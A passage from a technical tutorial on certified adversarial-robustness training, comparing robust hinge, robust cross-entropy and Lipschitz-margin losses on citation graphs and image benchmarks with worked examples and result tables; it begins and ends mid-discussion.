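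The dual problem then gives the certified margin. The unit can be on or off, so the dual needs a lower limit on its output, and s times its input is a valid one for any slope s between 0 and 1. Following Wong and Kolter, Zügner and Günnemann set the slope by default to the upper bound divided by the distance between the bounds, here 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The lowest possible input, −0.4, then gives a certified margin of

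$$1.5 + 2 \times 0.6 \times (-0.4) = 1.02$$

The true worst-case margin is 1.5, because deleting the first word only switches the unit off. A slope of 0 would have given exactly this value.

Searching for the best slopes closed this kind of gap for most nodes in Zügner and Günnemann's tests, but it hardly changed which nodes they could certify. With the default slopes, the average number of changes a node provably withstood was lower by 0.18 on Citeseer, 0.54 on Cora-ML (another citation network) and 2.3 on PubMed. They therefore kept the defaults for training. But the hinge loss depends on the margin's exact value, whereas a certificate requires only that the margin be positive, so the gap of 0.48 in the example adds 0.48 to the loss.

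The hinge loss is 2.197 − 1.02 = 1.177, and the clean cross-entropy at a margin of 1.9 is 0.139. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects their sum. A small increase in the output weight of 2 raises the hinge loss at a rate of 0.24 and lowers the clean cross-entropy at a rate of 0.026. Gradient descent therefore reduces this weight, which makes the margin depend less on words that an attacker can change. Training on clean cross-entropy alone would have increased the weight. Both terms also push the constant above 1.5, but papers of the other class will push it down.

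The gradient must also pass through the bounds, because they change with the word weights. When it does, the derivative of the certified margin is −0.32 with respect to the first word's weight and 0.72 with respect to the second's. An implementation that treats the slope of 0.6 as a constant would get 0 and 1.2 instead, so the hinge would contribute no gradient to the first weight.

With default slopes, computing a node's certified margins takes roughly as much work as running the network once per class, according to Zügner and Günnemann, and the bounds on the hidden units are the slowest part. Training image networks this way can take far more computation. Wong and Kolter's digit classifier took about five hours to train on one graphics card and needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

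In Zügner and Günnemann's plot of a full training run with the robust hinge loss, the average worst-case margin rose to the specified target. It fell under ordinary training, so fitting the clean data well does not by itself produce a robust margin.

### The gradient of an exact worst case

When one can find the worst change exactly, Danskin's theorem makes the gradient simple. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it for the maximum of a loss. For the minimum of a margin, with weights θ and a single worst change δ*, it becomes

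$$\nabla_\theta \Big(\min_{\delta}\, m_k(\theta, \delta)\Big) = \nabla_\theta\, m_k(\theta, \delta^*)$$

One finds the worst change, holds it fixed and differentiates the ordinary margin at that point. A small step in the weights may shift the worst change slightly, but the shift has no first-order effect on a minimum. The gradient of the robust hinge loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{RH}} = -\sum_{k:\; m_k(\theta,\delta_k^*) < M} \nabla_\theta\, m_k(\theta, \delta_k^*)$$

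with a separate worst change for each class that falls short.

The rule holds for the linear cat classifier. Its cat weights minus its fox weights are (2, −1), and the photograph is (2, 1). At ε = 0.5, the attacker lowers the cat-minus-fox margin most by moving the photograph to (1.5, 1.5), where the margin is 1.5. Differentiating this margin with respect to the two weight differences gives 1.5 and 1.5, the coordinates of the changed photograph. The exact formula for the linear worst case has the same derivatives.

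The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of changes and a margin that is differentiable in the weights. ReLUs violate the second condition at isolated points, which Mądry and colleagues consider harmless in practice. Ties between worst changes are a more serious problem. If two changes leave margins of 1 + w and 1 − w, both are worst cases at w = 0. The gradient of the first margin points toward a larger w, but the worst-case margin is 1 − |w|, so any step away from zero lowers it. This contradicts Mądry and colleagues' corollary that the gradient at any single worst change gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues made the same objection in 2023, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts, and proposed choosing the direction from several adversarial examples at once.

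*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that training with an attack that finds only an approximate worst case loses the strict guarantee but works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the approximation is poor.

### Training against changes to the edges

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, trained on worst cases of this exact kind. Their attacker adds or deletes edges, such as citations between papers, but does not change the words. The classifier first computes logits for each node from its own words, then averages them over the graph, using personalized PageRank scores as weights. A node's scores are the shares of time a random walker spends at each node in the graph if, at each step, it follows a random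 edge with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to the original node.

Changing edges alters the scores but not the logits that go into the average, so every margin is a linear function of the scores. If the attacker's only limit is per node, an algorithm called policy iteration finds the exact worst graph by repeatedly switching the most harmful edges. Adding a limit for the whole graph makes the exact problem computationally hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann use a lower bound in that case.

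Danskin's theorem gives a gradient that can be read directly from the certificate. Suppose that in the worst graph a node gives a weight of 0.5 to itself and weights of 0.3 and 0.2 to two others, and that on these three nodes, respectively, the correct class leads a rival by 4, leads by 1 and trails by 3. The worst-case margin is 2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 1.7, which is 0.497 short of M = 2.197. Raising the correct class's logit on the last node by one unit would increase the margin by 0.2, that node's PageRank score, and raising the rival's logit by one unit would lower it by the same amount. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradient through the network that produced the logits.

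Bojchevski and Günnemann trained networks with clean cross-entropy, with robust cross-entropy, and with the sum of the robust hinge loss and clean cross-entropy. The attacker could only delete edges. At the attack strength used for training, it could delete up to all but one of each node's edges, but it could not delete any from a set that kept the graph connected. They averaged their results over five random splits of the data.

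Both robust losses increased the share of certified nodes, and the largest gain, around 13%, came at the attack strength used in training. Robust cross-entropy certified more nodes than the hinge. On the test nodes of Citeseer, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70 for clean cross-entropy, 0.72 for robust cross-entropy and 0.73 for the hinge. The 0.01 difference between the robust losses means little without a figure for the variation between splits. It is more interesting that both beat ordinary training, because certified training on images usually lowers clean accuracy.

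The certificates in this experiment apply to the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct, so robust cross-entropy certifies more nodes but may not have higher certified accuracy. Bojchevski and Günnemann also trained a model against a weaker attack, and it was less robust but had the same F1 score.

Bojchevski and Günnemann tried the hinge because of the argument about false certainty, but they did not test it. The paper and its appendix include certified shares, F1 scores, running times and a plot of certified accuracy, but no measure of confidence or calibration. They also omit the value of M. The networks were trained with a fairly strong penalty on large weights (coefficient 0.05), which may have limited how large the logits grew under all three losses.

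## Choosing the target margin for labeled and unlabeled data

A target margin is a difference between logits, which is hard to choose by intuition, so Zügner and Günnemann worked backwards from a probability. With a single rival class, the correct class has probability p when its margin is

$$M = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They took p = 0.9 for labeled nodes and p = 0.6 for unlabeled ones, which gives the targets $M_1$ = 2.197 and $M_2$ = 0.405. They describe this as training the network to classify labeled nodes with a worst-case probability of 90% and unlabeled nodes with 60%. That description is exact only for two classes, and their citation graphs have three, six and seven.

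### Correcting for the number of classes

When every certified margin is at least M, each of the K − 1 wrong classes adds at most $e^{-M}$ to the sum in the softmax. After any allowed change x′, the probability of the correct class is therefore

$$p_y(x') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-M}}$$

Solving for M gives the target that a desired probability p requires:

$$M = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(K-1)$$

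| Number of classes | Guarantee from M = 2.197 | Guarantee from M = 0.405 | M needed for 90% | M needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 (PubMed) | 82% | 43% | 2.89 | 1.10 |
| 6 (Citeseer) | 64% | 23% | 3.81 | 2.01 |
| 7 (Cora-ML) | 60% | 20% | 3.99 | 2.20 |

On Cora-ML, the target margin guarantees a class probability of only 60% for labeled nodes and 20% for unlabeled nodes. At that lower limit, the predicted class has a probability of 20% and each of the other six has 13%. This is enough for a certificate, since the predicted class only has to remain the most probable.

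The original figures still hold for any two classes considered alone. At a margin of 2.197, the correct class is nine times as probable as its rival, so it has 90% of their combined probability.

The corrected guarantee is conservative, because the correct class's probability falls that low only if a single change brings the margins over all the rivals to exactly M. Usually one or two classes are plausible and the rest are much less likely. If the closest of six rivals has a certified margin of 2.197 and the other five have margins of 5, the worst-case probability is at least 87%. The certified margins can also be loose, as they were for the cat photograph. A network that meets the target on Cora-ML may therefore keep the correct class's probability well over 60% under attack, although the loss does not ensure it.

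Raising M to 3.99 would guarantee the 90% confidence, but it would overshoot for a paper with only one plausible rival. A margin of 3.99 then means a confidence of about 98%, while the simple target would have been right. If the labels are noisy, the higher target can cause overconfidence, as with the photographs of which 80% showed cats.

One could avoid the choice by capping robust cross-entropy itself:

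$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{RCE}} + \log p\big)$$

This loss is zero once the worst-case probability computed from the certified margins reaches p, whatever the number of classes. In the example with one close rival and five distant ones, p = 0.9 would require the closest margin to rise from 2.197 to 2.56 instead of to 3.99. Below the target, its gradient equals that of robust cross-entropy, so it would push the margins up more gently than the hinge does. Neither 2019 paper tested it.

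### A smaller target for labels that may be wrong

In these citation graphs, the network sees the words and links of every paper during training, but the class of only a few. It can compute certified margins for the unlabeled papers too, provided that it has a class to defend. Zügner and Günnemann use the class that the network currently predicts, a so-called pseudo-label. Their full objective adds up three terms:

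$$\sum_{\text{labeled}} \Big(\ell_{\text{RH}}(M_1) + \ell_{\text{CE}}\Big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{unlabeled}} \ell_{\text{RH}}(M_2)$$

The unlabeled nodes get no cross-entropy term. Their pseudo-labels serve only to make the existing predictions stable.

Some of the network's predictions for unlabeled nodes are wrong, and a large target would train it to make those errors with high confidence. Zügner and Günnemann gave unlabeled nodes the smaller target so that the model could leave uncertain nodes near the decision boundary.

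The smaller target can still make the network more confident in a wrong prediction. Suppose that there are two classes, that the network favors the wrong one by a margin of 0.1, or 52% confidence, and that an attacker can reduce this margin by 0.3. The certified margin is then −0.2, and the hinge loss raises it until it reaches 0.405. If the attacker's effect stays the same, the clean margin ends at 0.705, or 67% confidence. If the network instead learns to ignore the words that the attacker would change, its confidence can stop at 60%. With $M_1$ as the target, the confidence would have ended between 90% and 92%.

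Zügner and Günnemann claim on their conference poster that the loss for unlabeled nodes mitigates overconfidence in predictions that may be incorrect. That is plausible if the alternative is an unlimited reward on the same pseudo-labels. But compared with leaving the unlabeled nodes out of the loss, the hinge's direct effect is to raise confidence, because it penalizes worst-case margins below a minimum and sets no maximum for confidence.

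For the same reason, not correcting $M_2$ for the number of classes may have been fortunate. The network classified 68% of the unlabeled Citeseer papers correctly, and its accuracy on the most doubtful ones was presumably much lower. With the correction, the minimum confidence would have been 60% instead of 23%, which would have forced the network to be overconfident on any group of papers it classified with, say, 40% accuracy.

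### Robust cross-entropy on pseudo-labels

Zügner and Günnemann argue that robust cross-entropy cannot do this. One could train a network, treat its predicted probabilities for the unlabeled nodes as the true ones, and continue training with robust cross-entropy. For two classes and a predicted probability q, the loss is then lowest when the certified margin equals log(q / (1 − q)) and rises on both sides.

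If q is 60%, the best certified margin is 0.405, which happens to equal $M_2$. The hinge accepts any margin above 0.405, but robust cross-entropy pulls larger margins back down. If the network could now classify the paper with a certified margin of 2, the derivative of robust cross-entropy with respect to the margin would be 0.28, so training would reduce the margin. Zügner and Günnemann object that this keeps the network at a level of uncertainty it could have overcome.

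If q is 98%, the best certified margin is 3.89, so the network has to stay 98% confident even after the worst allowed change, whether or not the prediction was right. The hinge again requires a margin of only 0.405.

The second objection is stronger. A calibrated classifier should keep a 60% prediction at 60% if 60% of such predictions are right. The uncertainty would also probably not last if the training were repeated with fresh predictions, as Zügner and Günnemann imagine. The loss matches the worst-case margin to the old clean margin, so the new clean margin is larger by the amount the attacker can remove. If that amount is 0.5 each time, a confidence of 60% grows to 71% after one round and 80% after two. Repeated training would then make cautious predictions overconfident, unless the network learned to resist the attacker's changes completely.

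The remaining option is to treat the predicted class as certain and apply robust cross-entropy. Zügner and Günnemann liken this to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions as if they were true labels. They did not include a network trained this way in their comparison.

### Training in two stages

Zügner and Günnemann first train on the labeled nodes alone, with the hinge at $M_1$ and clean cross-entropy, until the loss converges. They then add the unlabeled nodes and train to convergence again. An untrained network's predictions are close to arbitrary, and applying the hinge to the unlabeled nodes from the start would have stabilized those predictions before training on the labels could correct them.

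In the runs with unlabeled nodes, each batch contains 20 nodes drawn from the whole graph. Only a tenth of the nodes have labels, so on average a batch has two labeled nodes, which contribute a cross-entropy term, and 18 unlabeled nodes, which contribute only the hinge at $M_2$. The pseudo-labels can change after the first stage because the objective always uses the current prediction. If an update changes a node's predicted class, the hinge then applies to the new class's margin.

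### The experiment on three citation graphs

Zügner and Günnemann tested the objective on graph convolutional networks with one hidden layer of 32 units. They labeled 10% of the papers in each graph, about 300 on Cora-ML, 330 on Citeseer and 2,000 on PubMed, and averaged the results over five random splits. The attacker could change up to 12 word entries in a paper and its neighbourhood, but no more than 1% of the entries of any one paper. On PubMed that is five entries, so making all 12 changes requires at least three papers, while on the other two graphs all 12 can be made in one paper.

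Zügner and Günnemann chose an attack strength of 12 because ordinary training left many nodes without a certificate at that strength. On Citeseer, 17% of the nodes had a certificate, and they found a successful attack for two thirds of all nodes. On Cora-ML, they found one for a quarter of the nodes.

The table compares four ways of training. "Hinge" means the robust hinge loss plus clean cross-entropy on the labeled nodes, and "hinge, all nodes" adds the unlabeled ones. The fourth column gives the largest number of changes that a node provably withstands, averaged over all nodes.

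| Graph | Training | Certified share at 12 changes | Average changes withstood | Accuracy, labeled | Accuracy, unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Cross-entropy | 54% | 16.36 | 100% | 83% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.58 | 100% | 83% |
| | Hinge | 74% | 32.49 | 100% | 83% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 91% | 35.58 | 100% | 83% |
| Citeseer | Cross-entropy | 17% | 6.77 | 100% | 67% |
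| | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.62 | 99% | 69% |
| | Hinge | 54% | 15.51 | 99% | 68% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 76% | 18.48 | 99% | 68% |
| PubMed | Cross-entropy | 15% | 5.82 | 99% | 86% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.68 | 88% | 84% |
| | Hinge | 62% | 48.56 | 90% | 85% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 63% | 47.56 | 90% | 86% |

Adding the unlabeled nodes to the hinge loss gave the best results on Cora-ML and Citeseer, raising the certified share by 17 and 22 points respectively. When both losses used only labeled nodes, the hinge's certified share was 3 or 4 points lower than that of robust cross-entropy on these graphs and the same on PubMed. The gain of "hinge, all nodes" over robust cross-entropy therefore cannot be attributed to the cap alone. The cap may have made the pseudo-labels safer to use, but testing this would have required training a network on the same pseudo-labels without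 a cap.

The cap seems to reduce robustness to more than the 12 changes used in training, which is consistent with the hinge's lower averages noted earlier. With labeled nodes only, the gap between the hinge and robust cross-entropy was about 16% on Cora-ML, 17% on Citeseer and 4% on PubMed, although the clean cross-entropy in the hinge objective could account for part of it. Robust cross-entropy still had the highest average on all three graphs when the hinge also used the unlabeled nodes, though its lead on Citeseer was only 0.14.

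A designer who needs protection against more changes can train for more. Zügner and Günnemann trained networks for 12, 24 and 48 changes, and at each number, the network trained for it had the most certified nodes. Going from 12 to 48 on Citeseer lowered accuracy on labeled nodes from 99% to 87%, but on unlabeled nodes only from 68% to 66%. They attribute the small drop to the clean cross-entropy term. Raising M is less direct, because it requires a larger margin after the same 12 changes.

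Accuracy on unlabeled nodes hardly changed in any of the comparisons, so defending wrong pseudo-labels did not visibly harm the predictions. On PubMed, robust training lowered accuracy on labeled nodes to roughly the level on unlabeled ones. Zügner and Günnemann read this as a sign that robust training can improve generalization, but the gap between the two accuracies closed only because the network fitted its training labels less well, and accuracy on unlabeled nodes did not rise.

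They also write that almost every node is robust to attacks of the strength used in training, and that such attacks cannot do any harm. On a generous reading, this is true for Cora-ML, but 24% of the nodes on Citeseer and 37% on PubMed had no certificate.

Neither the paper nor the poster reports a calibration error or a reliability diagram. The closest evidence on confidence is a plot of worst-case margins during training, which shows labeled and unlabeled nodes each reaching their own target on average. A model with an average worst-case margin near 0.405 could still be much more confident on unchanged inputs.

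### How many errors have certificates

On two of the graphs, more nodes have certificates than are classified correctly, so some certified predictions must be wrong. On Cora-ML, accuracy is 100% on a tenth of the nodes and 83% on the rest, or 84.7% overall, while 91% of the nodes have certificates. At least 6% of all nodes are therefore both misclassified and certified, which is about two errors in every five. On Citeseer, overall accuracy is 71% and 76% of the nodes have certificates, so at least one error in six has a certificate. The actual numbers are probably higher, because these minimums assume that every correct prediction has a certificate. On PubMed, the certified share is lower than the accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show whether any certified predictions are wrong.

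The table does not include certified accuracy, but the same arithmetic bounds it. Certified accuracy is highest if as many errors as possible are among the uncertified nodes, and lowest if every misclassified node is certified.

| | Robust cross-entropy | Hinge, all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 62–77% | 76–85% |
| Citeseer | 30–58% | 47–71% |

On Cora-ML the ranges barely overlap, so the additional certificates almost certainly include many correct predictions. On Citeseer the ranges are too wide to tell, although it would be surprising if the additional certificates were all for incorrect predictions.

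Zügner and Günnemann found that, in networks with ordinary training, a node tends to be more robust if the network assigns the same class to most papers within two links of it. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that withstood 50 or more changes had a neighbourhood in which at least 80% of the papers shared one predicted class. These predictions need not be correct, so a cluster of linked papers that the network misclassifies in the same way could receive certificates as strong as those of a cluster it classifies correctly. A hinge loss on pseudo-labels would reinforce the predictions in both.

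### Later uses in graph learning

Bojchevski and Günnemann applied the hinge only to labeled nodes and left unlabeled nodes for future work. They had labels for 20 papers per class, which on Citeseer is 120 of 3,312 papers. With so few labels, pseudo-labels could probably have helped even more than in the experiment on word changes, but more of them might also have been wrong.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* compares the hinge with the uncapped binary cross-entropy more fully on the same three graphs, again with 10% of the nodes labeled, 12 allowed changes and five random splits. It uses the hinge to stop the certified margins from growing indefinitely, and recommends a larger threshold for labeled nodes than for unlabeled ones. The table shows the share of nodes certified when training with Zügner and Günnemann's bounds.

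| Loss on labeled nodes | Loss on unlabeled nodes | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | None | 60.8% | 25.5% | 23.1% |
| Hinge | None | 74.6% | 51.4% | 81.1% |
| Binary cross-entropy | None | 76.5% | 54.8% | 79.7% |
| Hinge | Hinge | 91.7% | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Binary cross-entropy | Hinge | 90.6% | 76.2% | 79.7% |

The pattern is the same as in 2019. Adding unlabeled nodes improves the hinge loss's results by 17 points on Cora-ML and 26 on Citeseer, but by almost nothing on PubMed, possibly because 2,000 labels already bring a small network close to its limit. The uncapped loss is 2 or 3 points ahead of the hinge on the two smaller graphs without unlabeled nodes, but the hinge is 1 or 2 points ahead on all three once they are included. Test accuracy was never more than 1.3 points below that of ordinary training.

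The shares for Cora-ML and Citeseer are close to those from 2019, but the hinge loss reached 81% on PubMed instead of 62%. The later paper used a slightly tighter certificate for evaluation, but this added less than one point at similar strengths on networks with ordinary training, so most of the difference must come from the training. Since the result for one loss changed by 19 points between two papers that describe nearly the same procedure, gaps of 2 or 3 points between losses are weak evidence that either loss is better.

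The tighter polyhedra bounds did not improve training. Of 12 comparisons with Zügner and Günnemann's bounds, nine showed about the same robustness and three showed less. The paper tentatively attributes this to vanishing gradients, since its lower bound on a ReLU can have a slope of zero.

In this experiment, every run with unlabeled nodes used the hinge on them, whichever loss the labeled nodes had, so the results again do not show whether an uncapped loss on pseudo-labels would cause false certainty. The experiment also left out the clean cross-entropy term, on the grounds that the robust loss already uses the true labels. With the hinge alone, nothing in the loss rewards a margin beyond the target, on clean or perturbed inputs. These networks would therefore have been a better test than the 2019 networks of whether a cap limits confidence, but the experiment again reported only robustness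 and accuracy.

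## Setting the target in networks with a known Lipschitz constant

In the citation-graph experiments, the target margin came from a desired probability. When a network's Lipschitz constant is known, the designer can set the target more directly by deciding how far an attacker may move the input and using the constant to convert that distance into a difference between logits.

### From a radius to a margin

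Suppose the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most r. The logit vector then moves by at most Lr. The attacker loses the least by splitting this movement equally, lowering the correct class's logit by Lr/√2 and raising a rival's by the same amount. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 Lr, which is where the certified radius m/(√2 L) comes from. The certified margin at distance r is m − √2 Lr, so a hinge that reaches zero once the input has a certificate for r is

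$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,r - m\big)$$

Brau and colleagues give this hinge for the margin over the runner-up class. To require a certified margin of M as well, one adds M to the threshold.

A common benchmark radius for images is 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a network with L = 1, the target margin is 1.414 × 0.141 ≈ 0.20. In the same network, Zügner and Günnemann's target of 2.197 would require a radius of 1.55 even with M = 0, eleven times the benchmark. A target margin is therefore hard to interpret without the network's Lipschitz constant.

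Multiplying all the logits by 10 shows why:

| | Original network | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 10 |
| Margin of an input | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Certified radius | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Confidence with one rival | 55% | 88% |

The margin and the constant grow together, and the radius stays the same. Only the confidence changes.

If L can change during training, the hinge loss can fall without any input gaining a certificate. For example, dividing all the logits by 1,000 also divides the loss by 1,000. Fixing L at 1 or dividing the margin by L inside the loss prevents this. If the threshold includes a positive M, shrinking the logits cannot bring an uncertified input's loss below M.

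The factor √2 L is often larger than necessary because it covers the worst possible pair of classes. Using a separate constant $L_k$ for the margin $m_k$ over each class k gives a certified radius equal to the smallest $m_k / L_k$. For the cat photograph, the global constant gave a radius of 0.61. The margin over dog is 2 with a constant of 1.12, which gives 1.79, and the margin over fox is 3 with a constant of 2.24, which gives 1.34. The certified radius is therefore 1.34, which equals the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction.

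In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) applied this idea to the last layer of networks whose earlier layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. They gave each class a weight vector of length 1 that could point in any direction, and used the distance between two classes' vectors as $L_k$. Earlier designs forced the vectors to be perpendicular, so learning one class disturbed all the others. On CIFAR-100, the change raised a 15-layer network's clean accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%, with no change to the loss.

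### The Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss

Cross-entropy has a fixed scale in logits, which is a problem when the Lipschitz constant shrinks. Training often lowers the constant, because a smaller one means a smaller deduction from each margin. The upper two rows of the table give the robust cross-entropy loss for inputs with certified radii of 0, 0.15 and 0.30, when the target radius is 0.15 and there is one rival, whose margin has the constant $L_k$.

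| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.15 | Radius 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust cross-entropy, $L_k$ = 20 | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Robust cross-entropy, $L_k$ = 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Calibrated loss, p = 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| Calibrated loss, p = 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

At $L_k = 20$, an input on the decision boundary has a far higher loss than one with twice the required radius. At $L_k = 2$, the two losses are nearly the same, so training does little to move the first input away from the boundary. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) argue that this effect leaves training points too close to the boundary.

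Their Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss, or CLL, measures the shortfall in input distance instead of logits. With two classes, it is

$$\ell_{\text{CLL}} = \log\Big(1 + e^{(r - m/L_k)/\sigma}\Big) + \lambda L_k^2, \qquad \sigma = \frac{r}{\log\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Dividing the margin by its Lipschitz constant gives the certified radius, which is negative for a misclassified input. The loss divides the difference between this radius and the target r by a width σ. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the first term unchanged, so a small penalty λ is needed to stop the constant from drifting upward. On CIFAR-10, values of λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ worked about equally well.

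The designer sets the width by choosing p. An input on the decision boundary has a loss of −log p, one at the target radius has log 2, and one at twice the target has −log(1 − p). A small p penalizes violations heavily. A larger p allows more slack (the support vector machine term for tolerated violations) and produces a smoother classifier. As p approaches zero, σ times the first term approaches max(0, r − m/$L_k$), a hinge in input distance. CLL with little slack is therefore a slightly rounded hinge, although its slope never reaches zero.

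In the multiclass version of the loss, Losch and colleagues use an offset of 2r where the two-class formula has r, so the loss passes its halfway point only at twice the target radius. They also report experiments with p up to 0.8, although the formula for σ breaks down at p = 0.5. Their code probably uses p/2 in place of p, because the constants in their tables match 1/σ with that change. For example, the constant for r = 0.5 and p = 0.01 is 10.6.

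The first test of the loss used two interlocking crescents of points separated by a margin of known width. A seven-layer network trained with CLL and very little slack classified every point correctly with a certificate at that width. GloRo, an earlier loss by Leino and colleagues that adds the possible effect of an attack to the rival classes' logits, left some points uncertified and produced a smoother boundary. CLL with p = 0.25 gave much the same result as GloRo, which supports the explanation that excess slack caused GloRo's result.

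On images, they replaced the loss in several published designs and chose r and p so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of the original. The table gives percentages, and the CLL results are averages over nine runs. CPL and SLL are two kinds of layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
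|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | GloRo | 77.4 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 24.8 |
| | CLL | 77.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large CPL network | Original | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| | CLL | 78.8 | 65.9 | 51.6 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large SLL network | Original | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| | CLL | 73.0 | 65.5 | 57.8 | 51.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small network | GloRo | 39.5 | 23.9 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
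| | CLL | 39.8 | 25.9 | 16.5 | 10.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the gains for the small network and the CPL network grow with the radius, while on Tiny-ImageNet the gains are about two points at all three radii. CLL did not improve the SLL network, which Losch and colleagues attribute to the adjustable offset and width already in that network's original loss. On the small CIFAR-10 network, part of the gain may come from tighter certificates. The largest rate of change that a search found was 80% of the proven bound with CLL, against 71% with GloRo.

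Increasing the slack also lowers clean accuracy, though it raises certified accuracy up to a point. On the same network, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy at 36/255 peaked at 61.9% with p = 0.4. A larger target can compensate for less slack. On Tiny-ImageNet, r = 0.75 with p = 0.005 gave slightly higher clean accuracy than r = 0.5 with p = 0.05 (37.5% against 37.1%) and slightly higher certified accuracy at 36/255 (26.0% against 25.7%). Certified accuracy at 108/255 was the same for both.

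"Calibrated" here means that the width of the loss matches the width of the margin, not that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. If one drops the offset r after training, as Losch and colleagues do, the two-class formula gives every input with a certified radius of r a probability of 1 − p, whether 99% or 60% of such predictions are right. Applying a softmax to the raw logits is no better. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the largest Lipschitz constant between two classes was 709, so a certified radius of 36/255 for that pair requires a margin of 100, which the softmax turns into a confidence of almost 100%.

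### An uncapped reward for larger certificates

Singla and colleagues argue that once cross-entropy is small, its gradients no longer increase the margin, even if the network could learn a larger one. This seems to contradict the complaint that cross-entropy never stops rewarding larger margins.

Both claims rest on the same slope, which never reaches zero. With one rival, it soon halves each time the margin grows by 0.7. Losch and colleagues list a largest margin constant of 5.6 for a 20-layer network of the type that Singla and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. (The constant exceeds √2, presumably because it includes the pixel rescaling before the first layer.) With this constant, certificates for 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 require margins of 0.79, 1.58 and 2.37, where the slope is 0.31, 0.17 and 0.09. Going beyond the last radius still lowers the loss, but a misclassified input affects the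 weights up to eleven times as strongly.

A small slope in the loss matters more when the network can rescale its logits. An unconstrained network that fits its training data can raise all its margins at once by enlarging the last layer, so even a slope of 0.01 can keep confidence growing. Singla and colleagues fix the Lipschitz constants of the earlier layers and the lengths of the last layer's weight vectors, so their networks can increase a margin only by changing the function itself. This usually means moving the decision boundary away from the input, and the loss on other inputs may push the boundary the other way. Cross-entropy can therefore be too weak to enlarge certificates when the scale of the logits is fixed, even though it encourages overconfidence in networks that can rescale them.

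Singla and colleagues' remedy, certificate regularization, subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{CE}} - \gamma \max\Big(0,\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)$$

where m is the margin over the closest rival. They restrict the reward to correctly classified inputs because an earlier version without this limit penalized errors so heavily that the certificates of correct predictions stayed small. The added reward has a constant slope of γ/√2 and no cap. In an unconstrained network it would be disastrous, since scaling up the logits would send the loss to minus infinity. The fixed Lipschitz constant is what makes it usable.

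The paper gives γ as 0.5 in its general setup but as 0.1 where it describes the results. With one rival, the regularizer's slope exceeds cross-entropy's once the margin passes 0.60 for γ = 0.5, but only past 2.58 for γ = 0.1.

The paper's headline gains also include a new activation function, so the regularizer's effect is clear only between networks with the same activation. On CIFAR-10, across eight depths from 5 to 40 layers, the regularizer raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 4.3 to 5.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. At 36/255, it added at most about one point. With 20 layers, for example, clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.3%, while certified accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.6% at 36/255 and from 31.0% to 36.0% at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, the gains at 108/255 were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The networks could evidently learn larger margins than cross-entropy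 had given them, but mostly on inputs that were already certified at 36/255.

### Offsets, temperatures and the EMMA loss

Other designs strengthen the pull below a target and weaken it above. Brau and colleagues describe a loss by Prach and Lampert that subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's logit and divides all logits by a temperature T before computing cross-entropy. In margins, it is

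$$\ell = T \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{(\xi - m_k)/T}\Big)$$

The gradient stays large until the margins approach ξ and then shrinks, more abruptly for a smaller T. As T approaches zero, the loss becomes a hinge on the margin over the highest-scoring wrong class, with target ξ. T is used only in training and is separate from the temperature in temperature scaling. CLL also corrects for a changing Lipschitz constant, but this correction is unnecessary when the constant is always 1.

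The EMMA loss, short for efficient margin maximization, adjusts the required radius for each input and rival during training. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*:

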